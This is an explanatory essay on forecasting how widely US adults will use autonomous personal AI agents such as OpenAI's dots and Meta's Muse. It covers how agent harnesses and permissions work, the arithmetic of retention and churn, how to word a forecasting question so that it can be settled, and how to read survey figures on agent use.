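# Forecasting whether autonomous personal agents will become a lasting part of everyday life

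## What personal agents are, and how trying one differs from keeping it

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for an individual by acting in other software, with little step-by-step direction. Someone might ask one to book a trip, claim a refund, rearrange a week of appointments or write to a landlord. Two prominent examples at the end of 2026 are OpenAI's dots, offered inside ChatGPT, and Meta's Muse, which people message in its own app or in WhatsApp.

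Companies and hobbyists have been launching such agents since 2023. Several drew large audiences, and some lost most of their audience within months. A forecaster cannot tell from the launch alone whether the current ones will last. That depends partly on what the software does and what people must hand over to it. It also depends on how many people have tried an agent and how many still use it, two numbers that are easy to confuse.

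### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) gives the example of a dot that notices a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The account below follows this short example from start to finish. Some of its details are illustrative, but the mechanisms are common to most current agents.

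A personal agent combines a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model the owner's goal, some notes from earlier tasks and a list of tools, such as a mailbox search or a web browser. The model then outputs either a message for the owner or a request to run one of the tools. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The agent is autonomous in the sense that this loop repeats many times with nobody typing in between.

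Suppose the owner once wrote, "Watch for price drops on things I buy, and get me the difference back." Some weeks later, the harness starts a run. The model first writes a plan: find the receipt, look up today's price, read the store's policy and make the claim. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a receipt for a television, with the model number, price and date. It opens the store's site in a browser and finds a lower price. It then has to check that the cheaper television is the same model from the same seller, and that the purchase is still within the store's price-match period. The later steps depend on this check, so an agent that misidentifies the model will go on to file a claim for the wrong television. The agent fills in the form, then stops to show the owner what it is about to send. After the owner taps "approve", the agent submits the form, reads the confirmation page to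 make sure the claim went through, enters the expected refund date in the calendar and sends a two-line report.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe dots as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer, that keep working between conversations. The owner's phone and laptop can be off for most of this work. According to the Japanese edition of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

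The run stopped at the claim form because of a stored permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for apps that people connect to ChatGPT. At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks before even reading from the account. At the second, it reads freely but asks before changing anything. At the third, it takes low-risk actions without asking, and at the fourth, it takes every supported action without asking. The standard account-wide menu omits the fourth level, though it may be available for a single app or account. OpenAI considers an action riskier when it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase. According to OpenAI's guide to connected apps, a task triggered by an event in a connected app pauses at any action that needs approval until the user reviews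 it. Two people with the same agent can therefore have given it very different powers, and this difference doesn't show up in a count of users.

Memory also persists after a run ends. The harness saves notes on the owner's preferences and past tasks, and gives the model the relevant ones next time. According to the launch page, a dot learns more about its owner's tastes, ways of thinking and standards the longer the two work together. If that holds in practice, it makes long-standing users less likely to leave, because they would lose what the agent has learned. But it also makes new users harder to keep, because the agent is least useful in the first weeks, when most people make up their minds about a new product.

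### Chatbots, coding agents and the border between them

A chatbot is an AI system that people use mainly by asking questions and reading the replies. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps draft the wording, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

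Coding agents run on the same kind of loop as personal agents, but inside a software project, where they read code, change files and run tests. Their mistakes are easier to catch and reverse, because a test passes or fails within minutes and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. A personal agent may take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a landlord.

In actual products, personal agents have become hard to distinguish from chatbots and coding agents. Since late October 2026, ChatGPT users on every plan have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar and have the chatbot update their events. Earlier that month, OpenAI let the Pro model in the ordinary chat tab split a task among several agents working in parallel. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) tells beginners to use Chat for a quick answer and Work for a larger task with an output they can review,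 and both are in the same product. People have also started using coding agents for other kinds of work. *How to Use the New ChatGPT*, a personal newsletter, describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a tool for local folders, files, apps and repeatable systems. Its writer tried Codex on business tasks that had previously gone to Cowork, part of Anthropic's Claude family.

It makes sense to apply the definition to the task rather than the product. Someone who asks ChatGPT what is on Thursday's calendar is using it as a chatbot, but if they then tell it, in the same window, to move the dentist appointment, let the school know and rebook the taxi, they are using it as a personal agent. Published totals of ChatGPT or Codex users therefore don't show how many people use agents.

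### From AutoGPT to dots

The short history of personal agents starts on 30 March 2023, when Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT, a free program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks and work through them. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but users soon found that it got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up bills. Consumer products followed in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, which worked a web browser, in January and a broader ChatGPT agent in July. In December ByteDance released its Doubao assistant as an agent built into a ZTE phone, and several Chinese apps then blocked or restricted it. In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the free agent now known as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and instruct through a messaging app. Its popularity surged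 early in 2026. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Three weeks later OpenAI unveiled dots, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* described OpenAI as joining a growing number of companies with such assistants. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported the move as a contest between the two companies.

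The terms of the dots launch limited who could become a user. At first a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the feature takes a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). For the first month, OpenAI did not count the use of dots against subscribers' allowances. Plus subscribers now get dots at no extra cost. The number of people who have used a dot will almost certainly jump in December 2026, but mostly because of the wider release, so the jump will be very weak evidence of how much people like the product.

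### Trying and keeping

Ortutay ended the report on Muse by asking "will people actually use it?" The word "use" can refer to several quantities, which product analysts name separately.

A trial is a person's first use of a product. A cohort is everyone who started using it in the same period. Retention is the share of a cohort still using the product after a stated time. Churn is the share of current users who stop in a given period. Penetration is the share of a whole population that uses the product. Active users are the people who used it at least once in a given period, usually a week or a month.

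In an invented example, 100,000 people try an agent every month in a country of 10 million adults. Of each monthly cohort, 40% are still using it after one month, 25% after two months, and 20% after three months, and nobody leaves after that. The table shows, in thousands, how many people from each cohort use the agent at least once in each month.

| Cohort | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
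|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started in month 1 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Started in month 2 | | 100 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Started in month 3 | | | 100 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Started in month 4 | | | | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Started in month 5 | | | | | 100 | 40 |
| Started in month 6 | | | | | | 100 |
| Monthly active users | 100 | 140 | 165 | 185 | 205 | 225 |

Four out of five people who try this agent give it up within three months, even though the bottom row rises every month and the company could truthfully say its user base has more than doubled since launch. Of the 225,000 active users in month 6, 100,000 are newcomers, most of whom will be gone a month later. Penetration also depends on who is counted, since 6% of adults have tried the agent by then but only 2.25% used it that month.

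Churn can fall even when a product hasn't improved. Between months 1 and 2 the agent loses 60,000 of its 100,000 users, a churn of 60%. Between months 5 and 6 it loses 80,000 of 205,000, or 39%. Every cohort behaves exactly like the first, but settled users, who don't leave, now make up a larger share of the total. An outsider who saw only the two churn figures would wrongly conclude that the product had improved. Retention by cohort avoids this mistake, so it is more useful to a forecaster. Unfortunately, companies have less reason to publish it.

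Suppose newcomers stop arriving after month 6, because the publicity has died down or a rival has launched. Active users fall to 145,000 in month 7, 125,000 in month 8 and 120,000 in month 9. The total nearly halves in three months, although the agent is no worse and has kept all its settled users.

A weekly count of active users cannot exceed the count for the month that contains it, and is much lower for products that people open only occasionally. A personal agent with a standing assignment, such as the dot that watches an internet bill in Keverenge's example, may run for weeks without its owner looking at it. Whether the owner is an active user in those weeks depends entirely on the company's counting rule.

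### Why the launch audience is a poor guide

The number of people who try an agent at launch is also weak evidence of how many will use it later. If 100,000 people a month keep trying the invented agent, it will have 585,000 active users in month 24. If nobody new tries it after month 6, it will have 120,000, even with the same launch audience and retention rates. Changing the retention rates, which nobody can know in the first weeks, would widen the range further.

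How much harm faulty or hijacked agents could do to the people around them in late 2028 depends on how many are still running and what each one can reach, and a launch-week figure measures neither. What agents can reach has been changing quickly. In the first ten weeks or so after dots launched, OpenAI let some owners text with their dot. Ortiz reported that it also let subscribers in the United States approve purchases and gave dots the ability to sign in to websites with stored passwords. Dots are due to get email addresses next.

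People who give up on an agent also complicate the count. According to OpenAI's instructions, changing an app's permission does not revoke access already granted. To stop future access, the user has to disconnect the account in the settings, which someone who just loses interest may never do. In 2028, agents could still have access to the mailboxes and calendars of some people who are not counted as active users.

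## Writing the question so that it can be settled

"Will agents catch on?" is hard to forecast, partly because people could still disagree about the answer in 2030, even with all the data. One person might count everyone who has ever tried an agent, and another only those who use one most days. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten was unsure what would count as an AI-created song in a forecasting contest, and their estimates ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the judging criteria.

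To have a definite answer, the question has to specify which people it covers, what counts as delegating a task, how often they must do it, how long the habit must last, and which source will be used to settle it.

### Five choices that change the answer

The choice of population can change the answer substantially. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports on a 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. This measure can count both parents in a household where only their teenager uses AI. Results also differ depending on whether a survey measures use by workers or adoption by firms. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* reports that about 41% of individuals in one late-2025 survey used generative AI for work, while another survey found that 78% of the labor force worked at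 firms that had adopted AI. Counting only workers can also mislead. Suppose that 25% of workers and 10% of other adults are everyday users of agents, and that six in ten adults work. The share among all adults is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 19%, so workers would pass a 20% threshold but adults as a whole would not. For a question about everyday life, the natural population is all adults.

"Delegating" is harder to pin down. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked workers whether AI now handled tasks that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, and one in five said yes for at least one task. That 20% could include workers who don't use agents, since an employee who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot instead of asking a colleague would qualify. Asking about "agents" by name is also risky. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what type of AI first came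 to mind, 29% named chatbots and almost nobody named agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that user surveys often don't separate agents from ordinary language models. A survey question is safer if it describes what the software did instead of relying on the word "agent".

It makes sense to count agents that act only with approval, because an agent that fills in a refund form and waits for its owner to tap "approve" has still done most of the work. In a YouGov survey, 56% of Americans said they would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. If those attitudes held, counting approved purchases would raise the maximum share of people that shopping agents could reach from 20% to 44%.

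People may also use an agent built into a phone without realizing it. In a March 2026 survey (Ipsos, 2026), 47% of those who said they had used Google's Gemini in the past week had seen an AI summary above their search results, while only 39% had opened Gemini and typed something. The sensible test for agents is whether the person asked for the task to be done. Rescheduling a delivery counts if the owner told the phone to do it, even if they think of it as just another phone feature, but not if the phone did it by itself after reading a text message, because the owner then delegated nothing.

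Among people who used AI for work in the same survey, 33% used a service their employer provided and another 11% used both that and their own. Use that an employer pays for is weak evidence that people want agents in their own lives, because a manager may require it and the employee may lose the agent on changing jobs. Whether the task was part of a paid job is a better test than who paid for the agent, because people also use company accounts for personal tasks such as booking a dentist. The October 2026 wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) uses this test to separate work from personal use. It also leaves out most use of coding agents.

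The share of people who count as AI users depends on how often they must use it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21% of US adults in November 2025 used AI daily for personal activities, another 16% weekly and 26% occasionally. The share could therefore be reported as 21%, 37% or a little over 60%. For agents, a weekly standard would include someone who uses one only to reorder groceries on Saturdays, and a strict daily standard would exclude someone who hands over work every day except Sunday. Three days a week is a compromise, but it excludes a person who gave an agent a single standing assignment months ago and has ignored it since, no matter how much the agent does. If standing assignments become the normal way to use agents, this standard will understate their spread.

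The question also has to specify how long the habit must last, because a single survey can coincide with a craze. If 24% of adults were everyday users in late 2028 and 15% a year later, few people would say that agents had lasted, yet a question about 2028 alone would resolve Yes. Requiring the share to meet the threshold in both years prevents this. But the question would then resolve No if the share rose from 19% to 35%, even though agents had obviously caught on by the second year. The requirement applies to the overall share, so the everyday users don't have to be the same people in both years.

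The last choice is which source will settle the question. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put past-week use of AI platforms at 65% of US adults in May, while Ipsos had found about 50% in March. Use may well have grown in those two months, but probably not by 15 points, so much of the gap presumably comes from differences in method. A forecaster could get the trend right and still miss the deciding number by that much. Company totals are worse, since each company picks its own counting rule. Stein tracked downloads of the tools that agents use, which shows what developers are building for, but software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, and a download doesn't show whether an agent ever used the tool. That leaves surveys, preferably ones with a probability sample, in which the pollster recruits people at random (from a list of addresses, for instance) instead of taking volunteers.

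### The main question and two companions

The main question is whether probability-sample surveys in late 2028 and late 2029 will each find that at least 20% of US adults are everyday users of personal agents.

A pollster could ask: "On how many of the past 7 days did you give an AI system or digital assistant, including one built into your phone, a task that it carried out for you in another app, website or account? Examples are changing a booking, filling in a form or sending a message. Please leave out paid work, single commands such as setting a timer, and times when it only gave you an answer or a draft." Anyone who answers three or more counts as an everyday user.

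| | Main question | Weaker companion | Autonomy companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US adults | US adults | US adults |
| What counts | Giving an agent a multi-step task outside paid work, with or without approval steps | Same as main question | An agent made a purchase or sent a message, outside paid work, that its owner had not individually approved |
| How often | On 3 or more of the past 7 days | On at least 1 of the past 7 days | At least once in the past 30 days |
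| Threshold | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| For how long | Late 2028 and late 2029 | Late 2028 and late 2029 | Late 2028 and late 2029 |
| Source | Probability-sample surveys | Probability-sample surveys | Probability-sample surveys |

Everyone who meets the main standard also meets the weaker one, so a forecaster who gives the weaker companion question a lower probability than the main question has made a mistake.

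A count of users doesn't show how much their agents do without approval, so a companion question on autonomy covers that separately. Its threshold is low, at 5% of US adults, because few people seem willing to let agents act without approval, but that is still roughly 13 million people. The question asks what the agent did rather than what its owner requested, so actions taken under a standing assignment the owner has forgotten also count, provided the owner knows about those actions. Fixed automatic replies and subscription renewals don't count.

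A few further rules apply to all three questions:

- A qualifying survey interviews at least 1,000 US adults between 1 October and 31 December, and the pollster publishes the result by 31 March. Using the same months in both years keeps the holiday shopping season from distorting the comparison.
- If one pollster runs several qualifying surveys in a year, their average counts as one result. If several pollsters qualify, the deciding figure is the average of their results.
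- The weighted estimate decides, unrounded where the data allow, regardless of its margin of error.
- A survey with different answer bands counts only if the bands put the share clearly on one side of the threshold.
- If no survey qualifies in one of the years, the question is void, unless the other year's result has already made the answer No.

The rule on answer bands excludes some otherwise good surveys. In March, Ipsos offered past-week AI users three bands: one day (34%), two to five days (49%) and six or seven days (16%). About half of adults were past-week users, so between 8% and 33% of all adults used any kind of AI on three or more days. That range includes 20%, so the survey can't settle a question with a 20% threshold. On agents, Ipsos asked past-week AI users whether they had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously, so the answers don't show how often they used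 one.

Sampling error has a large effect on the result, but only when the true share is near the threshold. For a simple random sample of n people and a true share p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 0.9 percentage points when p is 20% and n is 2,000. Weighting makes it somewhat larger. If the true share were exactly 20% in both years, each survey would have about an even chance of reaching 20%, and there would be only about a one in four chance that both did. The chance that both reach 20% rises to about 75% if the true share is 21%, and to about 97% if it is 22%. If each year's result were instead the average of three monthly surveys of 2,000 people each, the chance with a true share of 21% would rise to about 94%.

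### What forecasters are already predicting

Most published questions in this area are about AI in general. Metaculus' *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*, which has drawn 41 forecasters, specifies the population and frequency. But "use AI" covers anything from reading a search summary to running an agent overnight, and a single year's figure doesn't show whether the habit lasts. According to the factors listed beside the question, the adoption of personal computers would suggest 30% by 2030, AI tools are becoming less obvious to their users, and people may stop calling familiar features "AI". Because of the last two, reported use could stay flat while actual use grows.

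The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts, and its questions are more carefully written. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast that 15% of US adults will use AI for companionship at least once a day by 2030, and 30% by 2040, up from 6% in a July 2025 poll. The companionship question is probably the best model for a question about agents, because it specifies the population, the frequency, the kind of poll and a fallback. Its weakness is that it defines companionship loosely. The baseline poll left the term undefined, and the rules also accept polls about emotional support or social interaction. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of internet-using adults used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes", though not necessarily every day. A pollster who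 chose that broader wording could raise the result without any change in behavior.

The panel's median forecasts were that generative AI will assist 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that anyone can write, has copied this question. In Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the most likely band is 5–10%, at 38%, which fits the panel's median. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* has a higher median than the panel's, in the 20–25% band, but so few people have traded on it that the difference means little. The panel's views may also have changed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 slightly higher in spring 2026 than they had the previous summer.

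State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* predicts that a major retailer will report more than 5% of online sales from agentic checkout, as spending on AI agent advertising reaches $5 billion. Ahead of the October 2026 grading, it judged that no retailer had exceeded 5%. The prediction defines agentic checkout well, because the agent has to complete the purchase. Salesforce used a much looser standard when it attributed about 20% of online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI and agents, a share that would easily have exceeded 5%. The prediction's other criteria are weaker, because one retailer out of many is enough, a single holiday season would do, and the retailer supplies the number. No public tracker exists for the advertising spending.

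### How questions fail

Vague terms cause the most obvious failures. One Manifold question is about a prediction that web agents would start "working well enough to go mainstream" in 2025, which leaves the judge to decide everything except the year. Traders on Manifold's *Will more than half the US population actively work with AI daily* asked whether a Google search would count, and one held off betting more until the rules were clear. In another Manifold question, on whether agents have become "available & used", product releases count as evidence, so a launch could settle it before anyone had kept using the product.

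A source can also stop publishing. One Manifold question, on whether more than half of households will use AI assistants in routine decisions by 2030, resolves No if nobody publishes suitable data. Forecasters then have to estimate both whether the data will exist and whether use will pass the threshold. If there were a 60% chance of suitable data and a 50% chance of passing the threshold given the data (both invented figures), the right forecast would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, which a reader could easily mistake for pessimism about the technology. Voiding the question when there is no suitable data avoids this. The Forecasting Research Institute will instead run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults for its companionship question if no valid poll exists. For work hours, the last resort is an estimate by the expert panel, which guarantees an answer but doesn't measure use.

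The failures that are hardest to notice happen when a survey continues but changes. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) came from an online survey weighted to represent registered voters, and 60% of the participants had used AI in the past week. The next wave, in March 2026, used a probability sample of all adults and found about 50%. Anyone who compared the two directly would conclude that use was falling. In October, Epoch AI changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and replaced March's top answer, "6-7 days", with "5 or more days". It warned that such changes may affect the answers.

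Data revisions can also make a question hard to settle. When the expert panel forecast AI-assisted work hours, the organizers gave 2% as the 2024 baseline, and the median forecast for 2025 was 4%. A later version of the underlying study put the 2024 figure at about 4.1%, so by that figure the doubling the experts expected had already happened before they made their forecasts.

Good rules cover some of this in advance. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem* relies on a Gallup poll, and its rules cover the possibility that Gallup adds a separate category for AI. For the three questions here, a survey that changes its wording between 2028 and 2029 still qualifies if the new wording covers the same tasks and counts days in a way that shows whether the threshold was met. If the pollster asks both versions in the same wave,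 the older version determines the resolution.

Careful rules don't help if people misread the question. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI tutoring from their analysis because so many respondents misunderstood it, even though it came with definitions and a worked baseline. A pollster could catch similar problems with the agent question by first asking a few dozen people to answer it and describe the last task they counted.

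## Reading surveys of agent use

Pollsters have started asking Americans about agents, but their questions are worded more loosely than the main question. To estimate how far everyday use is from 20% today, a forecaster has to adjust the poll figures for who answered, what the pollster asked, and how many respondents probably misunderstood.

### One figure, worked through

In March 2026 Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI. In one question, respondents selected from a list every way of interacting with AI that they had ever tried. Nine percent selected "Used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks". This is the share who had ever tried such a system, not the share who currently use one or who used one in the past week. Someone skimming the results could easily confuse these, especially since much of the survey was about the past week.

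Ipsos asked this question only to the 1,032 people who had used AI in the past week, so the 9% is a share of that group. After weighting, the group represents 50% of adults. The share of all adults who said they had used an agent is therefore 0.50 × 9% = 4.5%, or about 12 million people. Rounding alone could put that share anywhere from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the 9% could be 8.5% to 9.5% and the 50% could be 49.5% to 50.5%.

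Because of the word "ever", the 4.5% includes people who tried an agent only once, such as someone who let ChatGPT's agent book a restaurant in 2025 and then forgot about it. But it leaves out anyone who had tried an agent but used no AI that week, because they weren't shown the question. If 1% of the half of adults who weren't asked had tried one, the total would rise to 5%.

Ipsos's margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence applies to a share near 50% of the full sample. For a share p of n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.045 and n = 2,021, the margin is 0.9 points, so the range is 3.6% to 5.4%. Roughly 93 people selected that option.

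Epoch AI refines this calculation in two ways. It replaces n with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. If half the respondents counted double, for example, the effective sample size would be 90% of the real one. It also uses the Wilson interval, which works better for shares near zero and never goes below zero. For 4.5% of 2,021 people, the unweighted Wilson interval at 90% confidence is 3.8% to 5.3%. In one of its spring 2026 polls, Epoch AI (2026) gave almost the same range, 3.7% to 5.2%, for the 4.4% of adults who had used Claude, so the weights probably make little difference.

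Changes in a share this small are hard to detect. If a second survey of the same size had found 5.5%, the margin on the difference would be about 1.3 points, and the rise could be chance. Even a statistically significant rise can be chance when pollsters test several services. Claude went from 3.0% to 4.4% to 4.3% over three polls and was the only service with a significant upward trend (p = 0.0448, one-sided). If a pollster tested ten services and none of them was growing, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed such a test (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Claude may well have been growing, but this test is weak evidence for it. The same caution will apply when pollsters start listing agents by brand.

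### Respondents who can't tell an agent from a chatbot

A survey's margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. In surveys of agent use, a larger source of error is probably respondents who misunderstand the question, because when few people use agents, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real users.

Suppose a share p of respondents have used an agent, a share s of those users say so, and a share f of non-users mistakenly say so too. The reported share will be p × s + (1 − p) × f. In a hypothetical example, 5% of past-week AI users have used an agent, 80% of them select that option, and 5% of the others select it by mistake. The reported share is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%, which rounds to the 9% that Ipsos found, but more than half of the people counted in the example have not used an agent. The same error rates would distort the result proportionally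 much less for something half the population does.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. A person who asked a chatbot for a long report and came back five minutes later could reasonably say that it had completed a task autonomously. An owner whose agent stops for approval at every step might say that it had not. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey from the summer of 2026 in which people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They averaged 48% correct, about what guessing would give. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. We therefore can't assume that people with more experience of AI will understand the terms correctly.

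People also use AI without noticing it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites a late-2024 Gallup and Telescope study that found about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features every week, but only 36% realized that these products used AI. For agents, such underreporting probably matters less at present than false positives do, since most people have to set an agent up before it does anything. It will matter more if phone makers build agents into features that already have other names.

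People tend to skip options in a long list, which could have lowered the 9%, but the list seems to have missed few people. In a rough check from the March survey, 44% of past-week AI users said they had created or edited images with AI when Ipsos asked a separate yes-or-no question, and 42% selected image generation from the list.

Careless respondents inflate small percentages. If 2% of a sample answered at random, with a 50% chance of selecting each option, they would add about one percentage point to the reported share for every rare behavior, which is more than a fifth of the 4.5%. Epoch AI's October wave therefore included a fictitious AI service. Epoch AI says that Ipsos removes anyone who claims to have used it and then delivers the data. A poll without such a check is less reliable on agent use than on chatbot use, even if the same people answered both questions.

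### Later readings, and who paid for them

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a newer and larger survey, which found that 8% of 7,675 US adults were using agentic AI in June 2026. The sampling margin is about 0.6 points. If both figures are right, the share *currently* using agents in June was almost twice the share who had told Ipsos in March that they had *ever* used one.

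Growth that fast is possible, since OpenClaw had become popular early in the year, but Muse and dots did not launch until September, and the survey's other results are a reason for doubt. The share using generative AI ranged from 32% of Boomers to 47% of Millennials, while SSRS had found 65% of all adults using AI platforms in a single week of May. This survey therefore found fewer AI users than SSRS but more agent users than Ipsos. About one in five of its generative AI users would have to be using an agent, compared with one in eleven in March who had ever tried one. The most likely explanation is a looser idea of what an agent is. Rijo notes that the press release does not disclose how the survey defined agents for respondents. The sponsor's email to journalists also put current use at 7% instead of 8%, though both could be roundings of about 7.5%.

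The sponsor was Channel V Media, a New York public relations firm that helps brands appear in AI answers. That service is worth more as shopping agents do more. This interest affects which numbers reach the headline, though, as Rijo points out, it doesn't make the data wrong. The headline used the 40% who would let an agent do at least one task, but the survey also found that 18% think agents are a good idea and 8% use them.

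Sponsored figures can be much further off. According to EMARKETER's *One-third of US adults use AI agents for discovery*, which used data from the marketing company Cordial and the survey firm Dynata, 33% of US adults were regularly or frequently using "personal AI agents" to discover or interact with brands in July 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that month, so a third of adults can't have been using agents in the sense that matters here. But many people were asking chatbots questions such as which running shoes to buy, and that would fit the description. A forecaster shouldn't use this figure to measure delegation.

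For countries outside the United States, Metro Atlanta CEO's *EY Survey* (2026) reports a finding by the consultancy EY that 24% of respondents in eight "Pioneer" markets, including India, mainland China and Brazil, had used autonomous AI. Two slower groups of markets were 11 and 13 points behind, which would put them at 13% and 11%. But 94% of respondents in the Pioneer markets said they used AI, so the sample can't represent the whole population in countries where many adults are still offline. The EY figures are more useful for comparing countries than for estimating how many people use agents in any of them.

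A Census Bureau survey came closer to measuring delegation, although it didn't mention agents. USAFacts reports that in June 2025, 4.5% of respondents said their household had used AI instead of hiring a person. This figure matches the March estimate only by coincidence. It would include a family that had a chatbot draft a will instead of paying a lawyer, even though no agent was involved. Someone whose agent moved a dentist appointment would be left out, because most people never hired anyone to do that.

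None of these figures shows how many people use an agent on three or more days a week, but the March survey allows a rough estimate. If everyone who had tried an agent used it as often as past-week AI users used AI in general, between 0.7% and 2.9% of adults would have been everyday users of agents. The low end counts only the 16% of past-week AI users who used AI on six or seven days, and the high end adds the 49% who used it on two to five days. The assumption is generous, because some people who had tried an agent had surely stopped using it. Starting from the 8% figure gives 1.3% to 5.2%. Both ranges include people who used agents only in their jobs, whom the main question leaves out.

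A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that 1% to 3% of US adults were everyday users in mid-2026. The share has probably risen since Muse and dots launched, and company usage data may help show by how much. Even from 3%, the share would have to grow almost sevenfold to reach the 20% threshold by late 2028.

### The pool that agent users come from

Most new agent users already use another kind of AI, and they may be able to start an agent by pressing one button in an app they open every week. The number of regular AI users is therefore a rough guide to how many people could quickly start using an agent.

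Of these surveys, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has the longest-running series on chatbots. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) tracks frequent use in the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls. But PYMNTS Intelligence's *Beyond the Try* (2026) found that use was largely flat at the end of 2025.

| Source | What people reported | Earlier figure | Later figure |
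|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Using AI chatbots | 33% (August 2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Rutgers | Having used a major AI tool | 50% (November 2024) | 72% (July 2026) |
| NORC | Using AI daily for personal activities | 14% (April 2025) | 21% (November 2025) |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Having used a conversational AI assistant | About the same (October 2025) | 49% (December 2025) |
| Edelman | Using AI on at least six days a week | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) |

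Pew's surveys probably slightly understate the rise in chatbot use. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one. The newer wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot and gave up, so the 2026 figure of 49% would have been somewhat higher under the old wording. Pew also skipped the 2024 question for the 28% of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots, but few of them can have used one.

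The level of use in the Rutgers survey is harder to trust than the trend. The researchers used a nonprobability sample and weighted it to match the population on age, education, region and several other traits. People who sign up for online surveys are probably more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education, and the weighting can't fully correct for that.

Edelman's figures matter most for the forecast because they measure frequent use. A jump of 11 points in five months is too large to be chance, but the March starting point looks low. Two weeks earlier, in February, 24% of adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots daily. Both surveys used probability samples, but Pew asked people "about how often" they used a chatbot, while Ipsos asked on how many days they had used AI in the last week. Someone who thinks of themselves as a daily user may remember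 only four days when asked to count. Most of the 11-point rise is probably real, but if the March figure happened to be unusually low, the growth rate will look too high. A forecaster shouldn't assume that frequent use will keep doubling every five months.

The main question counts days in the past week, so its result will probably resemble the Ipsos figures more than Pew's. A poll in which 20% of people call themselves daily users of agents would therefore not be good evidence that the threshold had been reached.

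Reports of a plateau need the same scrutiny as reports of a boom. PYMNTS concluded from its December survey that adoption had stabilized. The next survey began a day after that one ended, and PYMNTS Intelligence's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026) put adoption at 54% in January, up five points in a month. The samples were 2,439 and 3,497 people, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points on the difference, so the rise is probably not due to chance. A change of label is a more plausible explanation, since one report refers to "a conversational AI assistant" and the other to "consumer AI tools". Either way, the plateau is weak evidence that AI use was close to its ceiling. NORC's figures could also look like a plateau if someone read only the end of the series. Daily personal use went from 19% in August 2025 to 21% in November, which is within the margin of error for samples of about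 1,100.

Pew has asked since 2022 how often people interact with AI of any kind. The share who said at least once a day fell from 41% in December 2022 to 34% in February 2024, then rose to 51% in February 2026. People probably didn't use less AI in the year after ChatGPT came out. They may have changed their minds about what counts as AI, thinking first of recommendations and voice assistants and later mainly of chatbots. Surveys of agent use could have the same problem. If people in 2028 think of an agent as something that runs a business overnight, they may not mention the one that reorders their contact lenses.

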